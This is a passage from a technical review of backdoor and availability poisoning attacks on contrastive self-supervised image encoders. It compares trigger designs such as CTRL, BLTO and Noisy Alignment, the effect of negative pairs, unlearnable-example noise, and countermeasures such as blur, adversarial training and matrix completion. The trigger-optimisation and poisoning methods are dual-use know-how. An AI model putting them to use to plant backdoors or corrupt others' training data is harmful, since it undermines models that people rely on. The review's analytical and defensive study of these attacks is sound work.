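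The encoders were trained on CIFAR-10 or STL-10, and the classifiers labeled images from other datasets, including ones of traffic signs and house numbers. The table lists success rates for six pairings of encoder dataset and classifier dataset.

| Trigger | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight warp (WaNet) | 5.2% | 10.9% | 18.0% |
| Colour filter "Xpro2" | 5.9% | 21.5% | 42.4% |
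| Colour filter "Kelvin" | 1.2% | 25.9% | 73.0% |
| CTRL's pattern | 3.3% | 29.3% | 98.0% |
| Visible patch, in a different attack | 96.1% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| The paper's own trigger | 98.0% | 99.1% | 99.8% |

The paper's diagnosis, that the older triggers are too similar to augmentations, rests partly on a theorem about the extreme case. Suppose an encoder $f$ has learned its task perfectly, so that $f(A_1(x)) = f(A_2(x))$ for any image $x$ and any two augmentations $A_1$ and $A_2$ used in training. If the trigger is itself one of these augmentations, an image of a cat with the trigger has the same representation as any other augmented version of that image. No classifier that uses this representation can then label the triggered image a dog without labeling the other versions dogs too.

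Real encoders are imperfect, and warping is not one of the usual augmentations. The paper argues that encoders learn to tolerate a wider range of small changes than they were trained on. As evidence, it reports that a SimCLR encoder distinguished poorly between warped images and ordinarily augmented ones. This shows that the warp has little effect on the encoder's output, but that could be because the warp is faint, whether or not it resembles augmentation.

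The diagnosis fits colour filters better, since training constantly changes colours. Even so, the Kelvin filter reached 73 per cent in one of the six combinations. Resembling an augmentation seems to make a trigger unreliable, but the trigger can still work.

The remedy is to search for a trigger that augmentation doesn't imitate. A small network learns to alter pictures with three aims:

- The altered pictures should differ from augmented ones in hue, saturation and brightness.
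- They should look almost the same as the originals.
- The encoder should represent them like pictures of the target class.

The attacker alternates between training this network and the encoder. The resulting trigger succeeded 99.1 per cent of the time on average, and the classifiers' accuracy on clean images hardly changed. With an encoder trained on ImageNet, the trigger averaged 98.7 per cent over three classification tasks, compared with 11.0 per cent for ISSBA, an older invisible trigger.

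These figures show that an inconspicuous trigger can survive augmentation, but they don't show that it worked because it avoided resemblance. The trigger network also learned to move pictures towards the target class, which the older triggers could not learn to do. The attacker also retrained the encoder to respond to the trigger, so the 99 per cent figure is weak evidence of what the same trigger would achieve through poisoned data. Sun and colleagues optimised their trigger against simulated training, which is closer to data poisoning.

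### Does stronger augmentation protect?

Blur defends against fine patterns, and clean accuracy was slightly higher with it. The random noise that weakened CTRL had to be strong, about 10 per cent of the brightness range, and it lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points. Li and colleagues point out that a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell how much noise is enough.

Blur doesn't stop coarser triggers. On CIFAR-10, the patch attack still worked when training used the same blur that stopped CTRL. Even a faint trigger can survive if the attack uses composites. When Chen and colleagues replaced the patch in Noisy Alignment with a trigger blended into the picture, the success rate on ImageNet-100 rose from 82.3 to 88.2 per cent.

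An attacker can also respond to blur by using wider ripples or a stronger pattern. Li and colleagues say that both changes make CTRL more effective but easier to see. The added visibility matters little when nobody inspects the training images.

Changing the crops is harder, because patches and composites require opposite changes. Smaller crops would exclude more patches. In the CIFAR-10 example, reducing the crop width from 22 to 16 pixels lowers the chance that both views contain a randomly placed patch from 26 to 5 per cent. But small crops also show less of the object, and they can still separate the two halves of a composite. Very large crops stopped Noisy Alignment but greatly reduced clean accuracy, and they would keep most patches in both views.

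## What negative pairs do to a trigger

In SimCLR and MoCo v2, which compare each view with negatives, a trigger can both lower and raise the loss. At a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent, about 199 of every 200 negatives lack the trigger, so an encoder that detects it can tell a poisoned image from almost everything else in the training set, which lowers the loss. But the trigger can't help the encoder tell one poisoned image from another. It makes them look more alike, and the loss penalizes similarity between different images.

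Clean images of the target class are negatives too. If the attacker puts the trigger on some pictures of dogs, the loss pushes those pictures away from clean pictures of dogs, but the attacker needs the two groups to overlap.

### How hard each negative pushes

In InfoNCE, how hard a negative pushes depends on its share of the sum in the denominator:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{e^{s^{+}/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

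A small increase in the similarity $s_i$ raises the loss by $w_i/\tau$ times that increase.

In an example with a temperature of 0.2, two views of a poisoned dog image have a similarity of 0.9. The negatives are one view of each of the other 255 images in a batch of 256. One negative has the same trigger and a similarity of 0.8, and the other 254 have a similarity of 0. Dividing each similarity by the temperature and taking the exponential gives 90.0 for the positive, 54.6 for the negative with the trigger and 1 for each of the other negatives. The negative with the trigger therefore accounts for about 14 per cent of the total weight, and each of the others accounts for 0.25 per cent.

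This example leaves out the clean dogs. On CIFAR-10, about 25 of the 255 negatives would be dogs, which resemble the poisoned dog more than trucks do. If their similarity to the poisoned dog is 0.5, the weights are as follows, with the remaining 13 per cent going to the positive.

| Negatives | Number | Similarity | Weight of each | Weight together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with the same trigger | 1 | 0.8 | 8.1% | 8% |
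| Clean dogs | 25 | 0.5 | 1.8% | 45% |
| Everything else | 229 | 0 | 0.15% | 34% |

Together, the clean dogs push the poisoned dog away more than five times as hard as the other poisoned dog does. If the encoder uses the trigger to lower the poisoned dog's similarity to the clean dogs from 0.5 to 0.3, the loss drops from 2.02 to 1.69. The negatives therefore reward the encoder for detecting the trigger, but part of that reward comes from moving poisoned dogs away from clean ones.

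In practice, the pull within positive pairs seems to be stronger than the push between poisoned images. In tests of MoCo v2 by Saha and colleagues, the backdoor's success kept rising until every image of the target class carried the patch. If the push were the main effect, the backdoor should have weakened once the trigger became common. But by then no clean target-class images were left to serve as negatives, so the experiment can't separate the push between poisoned images from the push between poisoned images and clean ones of the target class.

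### A batch and a queue

MoCo's queue can supply far more negatives than a batch. At a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent, a batch of 256 images contains about 1.3 poisoned ones, while a queue of 65,536 contains about 328. The number of clean negatives grows too, so the force pushing poisoned images apart increases far less than the number of poisoned negatives. With the similarities in the first example, the 328 poisoned negatives together have 22 per cent of the weight, compared with 14 per cent for the single one in the batch.

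The queue makes the push steadier. About 28 per cent of the time, a poisoned image is the only one in its batch of 256, and the encoder can then use the trigger without penalty. With the queue, this practically never happens.

### A trigger fitted to the training

Sun and colleagues argue that earlier attacks were weak partly because they ignored this push. The attacker relies on alignment to tie the trigger to the class, while uniformity spreads the poisoned images out and loosens the tie. Their attack, BLTO (short for bi-level trigger optimization), looks for a trigger that survives both. A small network $g$ alters pictures slightly, and the attacker improves it by alternating two steps:

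1. Train a stand-in encoder on data that includes target-class pictures altered by $g$. This imitates what the developer will do later.
2. Hold the encoder fixed and adjust $g$, so that the encoder represents altered pictures of any kind like pictures of the target class.

Written as one problem, the attacker solves

$$\max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big[f_g(t_1(g(x)))\cdot f_g(t_2(d))\big]$$

where $x$ is any clean picture, $d$ is a picture of the target class, $t_1$ and $t_2$ are random augmentations, and $f_g$ is the encoder that results from training on data poisoned with $g$. The problem has two levels because changing $g$ also changes the encoder.

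The table gives success rates at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent.

| Dataset | Attack | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 20.8% | 17.0% | 12.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CTRL | 32.2% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | BLTO | 91.3% | 94.8% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Patch | 33.6% | 41.6% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CTRL | 53.5% | 85.7% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | BLTO | 90.4% | 92.1% | 86.2% |
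| ImageNet-100 | Patch | 6.2% | 13.9% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | CTRL | 46.6% | 43.2% | 35.6% |
| ImageNet-100 | BLTO | 96.5% | 99.8% | 98.6% |

Both steps contribute. When Sun and colleagues left out the second step, success on CIFAR-10 fell to about 12 per cent with all three methods. When they left out the first, it fell to 72 per cent with SimCLR, 60 per cent with BYOL and 17 per cent with SimSiam.

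To support the argument about uniformity, Sun and colleagues computed Wang and Isola's two measures on poisoned images throughout training. BLTO's images had a lower alignment loss than those of the patch attack or CTRL, so views of the same image matched better. They also had a higher uniformity loss, so their representations stayed closer together. The pattern was similar with SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam.

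This describes a successful attack more than it explains one, because any attack that gathers poisoned images in one place will give them a high uniformity loss, whatever made them gather. The results with different stand-in encoders are more informative. The default was SimSiam, which has no negatives, yet the resulting trigger worked better on SimCLR than on SimSiam itself. Using SimCLR as the stand-in left the success rate on SimCLR almost unchanged, at 91.5 per cent. Evidently, a trigger doesn't have to be trained against negatives to work on an encoder that uses them. However, Sun and colleagues count SimSiam's stop-gradient step, which treats one view's vector as a constant, as another way of spreading images out, so their argument could still hold for uniformity in general.

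They also suggest that BLTO suffers less from the push because its trigger varies from picture to picture, which gives the poisoned images less in common, but they did not test this separately. The varying trigger also points to a simpler explanation. When the target class was *nautilus*, the network that generates the trigger drew tentacle-like patterns over the pictures. If the trigger looks like the target class, an encoder might confuse the two without any poison.

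### Does BLTO need the poison?

Chen and colleagues raise this objection. They report that BLTO's triggers succeed 80 to 90 per cent of the time on encoders trained on clean data. They therefore also give an adjusted rate for each method, apparently the poisoned encoder's rate minus the clean encoder's.

| Dataset | BLTO's success rate | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
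| CIFAR-10 | As measured | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adjusted for clean encoders | 13.1% | 9.1% | 17.7% | 15.6% |
| ImageNet-100 | As measured | 45.1% | 77.6% | 31.6% | 51.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | Adjusted for clean encoders | 34.0% | 47.1% | 23.1% | 33.8% |

The objection is strong on CIFAR-10, where the poison adds only 9 to 18 points. The trigger there is mostly an adversarial pattern that an attacker could also use against a clean encoder, so removing poisoned images from the training set would do little good. On ImageNet-100, however, the same subtraction implies that the trigger fooled clean encoders only 9 to 31 per cent of the time, so most of BLTO's success there came from the poison.

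Other results suggest that the poison may matter more on CIFAR-10 too. Sun and colleagues report success rates of about 10 per cent, which is chance, for clean CIFAR-10 encoders. If they used BLTO's trigger in that test, the two papers contradict each other. Dai and colleagues measured how much BLTO's trigger raises the average similarity of pictures from different classes. With SimCLR, the increase was 0.13 in an encoder trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 and between 0.02 and 0.04 in encoders trained on three other, clean datasets. One of these was STL-10, which also contains trucks, the target class. But the clean encoders were trained on different pictures, and triggered pictures can become more similar to each other without becoming similar to trucks.

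The groups also report different success rates for BLTO on ImageNet-100. Sun and colleagues report 96 to 100 per cent, Dai and colleagues roughly 80 per cent with large swings during training, and Chen and colleagues 32 to 78 per cent. Chen and colleagues blame augmentation, which they think damages faint triggers. That explanation doesn't fit a test by Sun and colleagues, in which BLTO's success rate stayed at 99 per cent when they added blur to SimSiam's training. Another possible reason is the amount of poison. Sun and colleagues poisoned 1,300 images, every nautilus in the dataset, while Chen and colleagues poisoned about 650.

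### Do clean images of the class protect it?

When the attacker poisons a whole class, no clean images of it remain to push the trigger away. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the poison covered all 500 apple images in CIFAR-100 but only a tenth of the truck images in CIFAR-10. CTRL did better on CIFAR-100 with every method, by 21 points with SimCLR, and by 62 with BYOL and 30 with SimSiam, which have no negatives. If clean images do protect a class, they can therefore do so without negative pairs.

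Li and colleagues found no such pattern. They too poisoned a whole class of CIFAR-100. CTRL did worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 when the victim trained with SimCLR or BYOL, and did better only with SimSiam.

PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder failed on CIFAR-10, which Dai and colleagues attribute to the many clean trucks in the dataset. This failure supports the view that negatives aren't essential. If negative pairs were responsible, the attacks should have worked with BYOL and SimSiam, which don't use them, but they stayed at chance there too. Thousands of clean trucks could instead interfere by teaching the encoder what a truck looks like, and a few hundred composites may be too few to change that.

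### Methods with and without negatives

BYOL and SimSiam train without negative pairs and are clearly vulnerable, so a backdoor doesn't need negative pairs. It is harder to tell whether they make an encoder more or less vulnerable.

The tables of Li and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues allow 23 comparisons between methods that use negative pairs and methods that do not, leaving out attacks that were at or near chance. Average attack success was higher with negatives in 12 comparisons and higher without them in 11. Some of the differences are tiny, but others are large and point in opposite directions. In Chen and colleagues' ImageNet-100 tests, the patch attack averaged 42 per cent with negatives and 61 per cent without, while CorruptEncoder+ averaged 49 per cent with negatives and 23 per cent without. On CIFAR-10, the patch attack was more successful with negatives,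 averaging 68 per cent compared with 55 per cent without.

The most consistent sign that negative pairs protect against a trigger comes from Saha and colleagues, whose patch caused more false positives with BYOL, which has no negatives, than with MoCo v2 for all ten target classes. But BYOL was also about 11 points more accurate, and a better encoder groups the target class more tightly, which could explain the difference. With MSF, which also has no negatives, the patch caused more false positives than with MoCo v2 for seven of the ten classes but fewer for the other three. For tabby cats, it caused 35 with MSF and 1,480 with MoCo v2.

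MoCo v2 stands out in one respect in the table, which shows how much each trigger raised the average similarity of pictures in Dai and colleagues' tests on poisoned CIFAR-10.

| Attack | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| CTRL | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| BLTO | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Noisy Alignment | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.38 |

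Triggered pictures gathered least under MoCo v2 for all four attacks. The same was true on ImageNet-100 for BLTO and Noisy Alignment, the two attacks that worked there. Negatives might push poisoned images apart, but they can't explain this result alone, because SimCLR also uses them and its triggered pictures gathered about as much as BYOL's or more. The cause must be more specific to MoCo v2. Two candidates are the steady push from its queue and the quality of its encoder, since MoCo v2 had the lowest clean accuracy of the four methods on both datasets. Weaker gathering didn't always prevent the attacks from working. BLTO still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, and Noisy Alignment more than 88 per cent.

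The way CorruptEncoder's effect changes during training is another reason to doubt that negatives determine the outcome. It often peaks early and then declines, with BYOL as well as MoCo v2. Chen and colleagues suspect that uniformity is the cause, because later training spreads the images out and weakens the link between trigger and class. If they are right, BYOL must spread images out enough to weaken a backdoor, even though its loss has no term for this.

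### Changing the temperature and the batch

Varying the temperature within one method isolates the effect of negatives better than comparing methods, which differ in many other ways. The temperature directly changes how strongly negatives repel the image. At a low temperature, the weight concentrates on the negatives most similar to the image, and for a poisoned image these include others with the same trigger.

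Sun and colleagues tested BLTO against SimCLR on CIFAR-10 at four temperatures. Their paper seems to have swapped the numbers in two tables, because the table labelled as MoCo results contains their standard SimCLR result and lists a 91 per cent success rate for an encoder without a backdoor. The numbers fit the theory once they are swapped back. The middle column below repeats the first calculation, with 255 negatives, for each temperature.

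| Temperature | Weight of the one negative with the same trigger | BLTO's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26% | 90.9% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 91.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 95.5% |
| 0.8 | 1.0% | 96.8% |

The attack did slightly better, by six points, as training pushed similar images apart less strongly. Variation between training runs could explain part of that difference.

Batch size made no clear difference to BLTO, which succeeded 90.9 per cent of the time with batches of 256 images, 91.3 per cent with 512 and 89.4 per cent with 1,024. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, the number of poisoned images in a batch rises from about 3 to 10 over this range, but their share stays the same, and the weights depend mainly on that share.

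After the same correction, the MoCo results are 82 per cent for BLTO, 27 per cent for CTRL and 12 per cent for the patch, all lower than with SimCLR. MoCo's queue held 4,096 representations, about 41 of them poisoned. But the temperature was also lower, at 0.1 instead of 0.2, so the queue may not be the reason for the lower results.

None of these experiments varies the queue length alone, or tests hard-negative sampling, in which training picks negatives that resemble the image. For a poisoned image, such sampling should pick other poisoned images especially often, and so push them apart harder. BLTO is a poor choice for measuring the effect, because on CIFAR-10 its trigger may work largely without the poison. Repeating the temperature test with the patch or CTRL, which depend on the poison, would show much more clearly how far negatives weaken a backdoor.

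## Poisoning that spoils the whole encoder

Availability poisoning aims to make an encoder fail on ordinary images, which a backdoored encoder still handles well. The attacker adds noise to the training images but not to the test images. In most experiments, the noise can change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people hardly notice.

### A shortcut to the label

Researchers first made such noise for supervised training, in two seemingly opposite ways. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) introduced error-minimising noise. The attacker alternately trains a network and adjusts the noise to lower that network's loss, until the pictures seem to leave nothing to learn. Adversarial poisoning starts with a trained classifier and alters each picture until the classifier assigns it to another class. For example, the classifier might classify a picture labelled *dog* as a frog.

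Both methods mark the pictures in a way that reveals their labels. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a linear classifier to predict the labels from the noise alone. It fitted four of five kinds of noise perfectly and the fifth with 91.5 per cent accuracy, but managed only 49.9 per cent on clean pictures. They also generated simple patterns that a linear classifier can separate by class, and these did as much damage as the optimised noise. A network trained on such pictures can predict every label from the noise without learning what the objects look like.

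A linearly separable pattern is enough, but other kinds of noise also work. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, tested noise that a linear classifier fitted only 42 per cent of the time. It still cut a supervised network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.5 to 17.4 per cent. They propose that effective noise lowers the mutual information between a network's features for clean and poisoned pictures. Across nine kinds of noise, the loss of accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.78 with this drop and only 0.03 with the linear separability of the noise. The correlation doesn't show that the drop causes the loss of accuracy, because a network that relies on noise would produce less closely related features for clean and poisoned pictures in any case.

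### Why training without labels mostly ignores it

He, Zha and Katabi (2022), in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, tested both kinds of noise, adversarial and error-minimising, on encoders trained without labels. On CIFAR-10, adversarial poisoning reduced a supervised network's accuracy to 8.7 per cent, while SimCLR's fell only from 91.8 per cent on clean data to 81.5 per cent. Error-minimising noise reduced the supervised network's accuracy to 19.9 per cent but left SimCLR's almost unchanged at 91.3 per cent. MoCo v2 and BYOL were about as resistant as SimCLR.

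One reason is that the encoder has to match each view with its partner, and noise that reveals only the class doesn't distinguish the partner from other views of the same class. In a batch of 512 CIFAR-10 images, each view has one partner and about 100 other views from its class.

Augmentation is the other reason, and perhaps the more important one. In *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024) made error-minimising noise with labels and a supervised loss, but applied SimCLR's augmentations while optimising it. SimCLR's accuracy fell to 52.4 per cent, compared with 83.5 per cent when they set the strength of these augmentations to zero. Adding only greyscale conversion reduced it to 58.7 per cent. Noise made using labels can therefore affect a learner that doesn't use them, provided the noise remains effective after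 augmentation.

These figures also depend on which images the researchers used to train the linear probe. He and colleagues used clean labelled images, while Wang and colleagues used poisoned ones because someone who collects protected pictures may have no clean ones. In Wang and colleagues' test, adversarial poisoning cut SimCLR's accuracy to 48.4 per cent. When they switched to a clean probe, noise made with a supervised loss, including their own, became much less effective. The encoder had still learned useful features of clean pictures, but it represented poisoned pictures differently, so a probe trained on poisoned pictures worked poorly on clean ones. Noise made with a contrastive loss did similar damage with either probe.

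### Noise that makes two views match

He and colleagues call their contrastive version Contrastive Poisoning. The attacker trains an encoder $f_\theta$ and adjusts the noise $\delta$ to lower the same contrastive loss:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta;\; x+\delta(x)\big), \qquad \|\delta(x)\|_\infty \le 8/255$$

The method alternates between updating the encoder and updating the noise. To update the noise, the attacker must know how a small change in a pixel would affect the loss after augmentations such as cropping and recolouring. The attacker can calculate this because each augmentation is differentiable. Brightening, for instance, multiplies every pixel by a number, so the attacker can trace the loss back through it to the original image. The resulting noise still makes two views easy to match after augmentation.

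The attacker can add different noise to each image or the same noise to all images of a class. The table gives accuracy with a clean probe when the attacker poisons every training image and uses the same method as the victim.

| Dataset | Method | Clean data | Separate noise for each image | One noise pattern per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 91.8% | 44.9% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo v2 | 91.8% | 55.1% | 61.9% |
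| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 92.2% | 59.6% | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 63.6% | 19.9% | 34.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | MoCo v2 | 65.2% | 21.8% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | BYOL | 65.3% | 41.9% | 39.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 69.3% | 48.2% | 55.6% |

Random noise of the same strength lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than 2 points, so the damage comes from the poison's pattern. The damage also carries over to other tasks. A probe trained on clean STL-10 images reached 43.1 per cent accuracy on STL-10 with a SimCLR encoder trained on poisoned CIFAR-10, compared with 78.2 per cent with a clean encoder.

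With SimCLR and MoCo v2, adding the same pattern to every image in a class did less harm than adding different noise to each image, but with BYOL it did slightly more. This may be because SimCLR and MoCo v2 use negative pairs, which require the encoder to tell images of the same class apart, and a pattern those images share doesn't help with that. BYOL doesn't have this requirement, but it was the only method without negative pairs in the comparison, so this explanation remains a guess.

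Class patterns also cut the accuracy of supervised training on CIFAR-10 to about 10 per cent, which is chance, because they reveal the label directly. A trainer can't avoid the attack by labelling the images. But the attacker needs labels to make the patterns, and *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (Liu, Backes and Zhang, 2023) points out that averaging the images of a class exposes the shared pattern, which can then be removed.

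Separate noise made with a contrastive loss usually does little harm to supervised training. Liu and colleagues measured at least 93 per cent supervised accuracy on CIFAR-10 for noise made with SimCLR, MoCo or BYOL. Wang and colleagues found similar results for SimCLR and MoCo but report 11 per cent accuracy for BYOL.

### Alignment or uniformity

He and colleagues tracked the alignment and uniformity losses of a SimCLR encoder as it trained on poisoned CIFAR-10. Alignment was much better on poisoned images than on clean ones. By the end of training, the cosine distance between two views of a poisoned image was almost always near 0, while for clean images it could reach 1, meaning no similarity. The noise did not cluster by class. He and colleagues conclude that it acts as a shortcut for alignment, because the encoder learns to match the noise in the two views instead of the image content.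 Separate noise for each image widened the alignment gap further, consistent with its greater damage to SimCLR.

Later measurements cast some doubt on the claim that only alignment is involved. For each loss, Wang and colleagues subtracted the value on poisoned images from the value on clean images. They measured accuracy with a poisoned probe.

| Noise | Alignment gap | Uniformity gap | SimCLR accuracy |
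|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 0.05 | 0.03 | 89.0% |
| Adversarial, towards a chosen wrong class | 0.18 | 0.44 | 48.4% |
| Adversarial, away from the right class | 0.17 | 0.77 | 41.5% |
| Contrastive Poisoning | 0.55 | 0.87 | 38.7% |

The two columns have different scales. Alignment loss is 2 for two perpendicular views, while uniformity ranges from 0, when all vectors coincide, to about −4, when they spread evenly in many dimensions. On these scales, Contrastive Poisoning produces a gap of roughly a quarter in alignment and a fifth in uniformity.

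The second gap could follow from the first. An encoder that identifies images by their noise cannot tell them apart when the noise is missing, so clean images would bunch together as well as fail to match. Contrastive Poisoning has by far the largest alignment gap, which supports He and colleagues' account of their attack. But adversarial poisoning can do damage with a much smaller gap, at least when the probe also learns from poisoned images.

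### What a momentum encoder changes

He and colleagues found MoCo v2 and BYOL harder to poison than SimCLR and attribute this to their momentum encoders. In these methods the two views pass through different networks, so the noise has to make the outputs of both networks match. Normal training doesn't trace the loss back through the momentum encoder, and if an attacker optimises the noise the same way, they learn how to alter only one of the two outputs. Tracing the loss back through both networks strengthened the noise, lowering accuracy from 74.8 to 55.1 per cent for MoCo v2 and from 79.9 to 59.6 per cent for BYOL.

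Two later sets of tests are evidence against negative pairs as an alternative explanation for the difference between methods. In both, the attacker used SimCLR to make separate noise for each CIFAR-10 image, and the victim used one of four methods.

| Victim's method | Negative pairs | Momentum encoder | Accuracy, Wang and colleagues | Accuracy, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Yes | No | 38.7% | 38.7% |
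| SimSiam | No | No | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| MoCo v2 | Yes | Yes | 69.3% | 78.7% |
| BYOL | No | Yes | 79.5% | 87.3% |

The methods with a momentum encoder kept 30 to 50 points more accuracy than those without, whether or not they used negatives. Both papers report the same split on CIFAR-100.

Most of this protection disappears if the attacker also uses a momentum encoder. When Liu and colleagues made the noise with BYOL, MoCo v2 fell to 38.4 per cent and BYOL to 53.8 per cent, while SimCLR scored 47.2 per cent. A momentum encoder therefore mainly protects against an attacker who prepared for a different method.

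### How much of the data it takes

All these results come from attacks that altered every training image. He et al. also poisoned only part of CIFAR-10 and compared the result with training SimCLR on the remaining clean images alone.

| Share poisoned | Clean images only | With poisoned images, separate noise | With poisoned images, class patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70.6% | 59.1% | 76.5% |
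| 80% | 78.6% | 72.2% | 80.7% |
| 50% | 85.2% | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 20% | 87.9% | 88.1% | 89.5% |

With half the images poisoned, accuracy was 83.7 per cent, only 1.5 points lower than if the trainer had discarded that half. The poisoned images were nearly useless to the trainer, but they did little harm to what the encoder learned from the others. Images with class patterns even improved the encoder at every share in the table. Only separate noise on 80 per cent or more of the data was clearly more harmful than discarding those images.

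Supervised training can suffer more from a mixture of clean and poisoned data. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), a network trained only on the clean half of a dataset reached 91.2 per cent accuracy, and adding unlearnable examples lowered this to 69.7 per cent. But not every kind of noise has this effect. In Wang and colleagues' tests, supervised networks still scored 88 to 91 per cent with 80 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned.

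An outsider would therefore have little chance of ruining an encoder trained on web images, because availability poisoning requires control of most of the dataset. Buying expired web domains might supply enough images to plant a backdoor for a rare class. The realistic attacker is someone who controls a whole dataset. He et al. give the example of a hospital that wants to share X-ray images without letting others train on them.

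### Removing the effect of the noise

Adversarial training is the standard countermeasure in supervised learning. A poisoned picture differs only slightly from its clean version, so a network trained to give the same answer when a picture changes slightly should also handle the clean version. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) adds that error-minimising noise lowers only the ordinary loss. Adversarial changes to the poisoned picture raise the loss again, giving the network something to learn.

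He et al. tested two defenses against their own attack, a contrastive form of adversarial training and a new augmentation based on matrix completion. The augmentation deletes a random quarter of an image's pixels and fills them in from the simpler patterns in the rest of the image, which removes much of the fine noise. The table shows SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Countermeasure | Separate noise for each image | One noise pattern per class |
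|---|---|---|
| Weak random noise | 54.1% | 90.3% |
| Strong random noise | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| Slight blur | 47.8% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial training | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| Matrix completion | 85.6% | 88.2% |

Weak noise or blur almost removes the effect of class patterns. Separate noise is harder to counter, and only adversarial training and matrix completion worked well against both. Matrix completion came within about 4 to 6 points of SimCLR's 91.8 per cent on clean data, but the attacker in this test had not prepared for it. Contrastive Poisoning became strong by taking the victim's augmentations into account, and an attacker who expected matrix completion might account for it in the same way.

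Wang and colleagues tested other countermeasures against five kinds of noise. Cleaning the images with a generative model before training restored SimCLR's accuracy to between 80 and 83 per cent, and adversarial training restored it to between 78 and 81 per cent. Both are about ten points below its accuracy when trained on clean data.

Newer noise has also weakened adversarial training in supervised learning. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, an adversarially trained network scored 85.1 per cent on clean CIFAR-10 and 83 to 86 per cent with eight earlier kinds of noise. Their own noise, which pulls the features of each class together, reduced the score to 70.6 per cent.

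### Noise for both kinds of training

Someone who adds noise to pictures to make them useless for training doesn't know which method others will use. If the noise stops only supervised training, a collector can switch to SimCLR and add labels afterwards. Later attacks are therefore designed to keep accuracy low even under the training method that the noise harms least.

Liu and colleagues' Transferable Poisoning alternates between adjusting the noise to lower a supervised loss and adjusting it to lower the alignment and uniformity losses directly. The second step doesn't need the details of any one contrastive method. Both steps use the same network apart from its last layer. With this shared network, the best of six training methods reached 41.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 84 per cent when the steps used separate networks.

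Wang and colleagues make their noise with supervised losses under strong augmentation, instead of contrastive losses. This takes under 3 hours for CIFAR-10 on one graphics card, compared with 48 hours for Contrastive Poisoning. The method has an error-minimising version, AUE, and an adversarial version, AAP. On ImageNet-100, AUE cut the accuracy of supervised training and all four contrastive methods to between 4.7 and 7.5 per cent. These results come from a probe trained on poisoned data, so they don't show that the encoders were useless.

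The reported results may also be hard to reproduce. On CIFAR-100 poisoned with AUE, SimCLR reached 13.6 per cent accuracy in Wang and colleagues' tests but 61.1 per cent in Liu and colleagues', close to its clean accuracy of 63.5 per cent. Each paper also ranks its own attack first on CIFAR-10. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the best training method reached 41.7 per cent accuracy on data poisoned with Transferable Poisoning and 54.5 per cent with AAP, while Wang and colleagues report 61.8 and 35.5 per cent. Part of the difference arises because Liu and colleagues also tested a contrastive training method that uses labels.

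Progress against SimCLR seems to have been slow since then. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues adapted their noise to contrastive augmentation and lowered SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 52.8 per cent, almost the same figure Wang and colleagues had reported for AUE two years earlier.

### Protecting personal pictures

Much of this research treats the poisoner as the person who needs protection. *Unlearnable Examples* proposed its noise as a way for people to stop companies from training on their photographs. It tested the noise on face recognition but acknowledged that many practical obstacles remained. A related tool, Fawkes, shifts the features of a person's photographs towards those of someone else, so that a model trained on them fails to recognise the person in an unaltered picture.

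People who protect their own photographs control only a small share of a dataset, but they don't aim to ruin the whole model. Zhu and colleagues tested this case in supervised training by adding noise to a single class. On CIFAR-10, all nine kinds of noise cut accuracy on that class from 95.9 per cent to 4 per cent or less, while the other classes were unaffected. On CIFAR-100, where one class is 1 per cent of the data, two of the nine kinds failed. These tests don't cover contrastive training, in which a collector could train an encoder on other people's pictures and then train the classifier with a few clean photographs of the protected person.

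Some common practices also get around the noise. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, started from a network pretrained on other images and froze its early layers. With one kind of noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79.3 per cent, compared with 13.9 per cent when all layers could change. They suggest that the frozen layers respond to natural shapes and filter out much of the noise. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, found that protected pictures remained useful for other tasks, such as dividing a scene into its objects.

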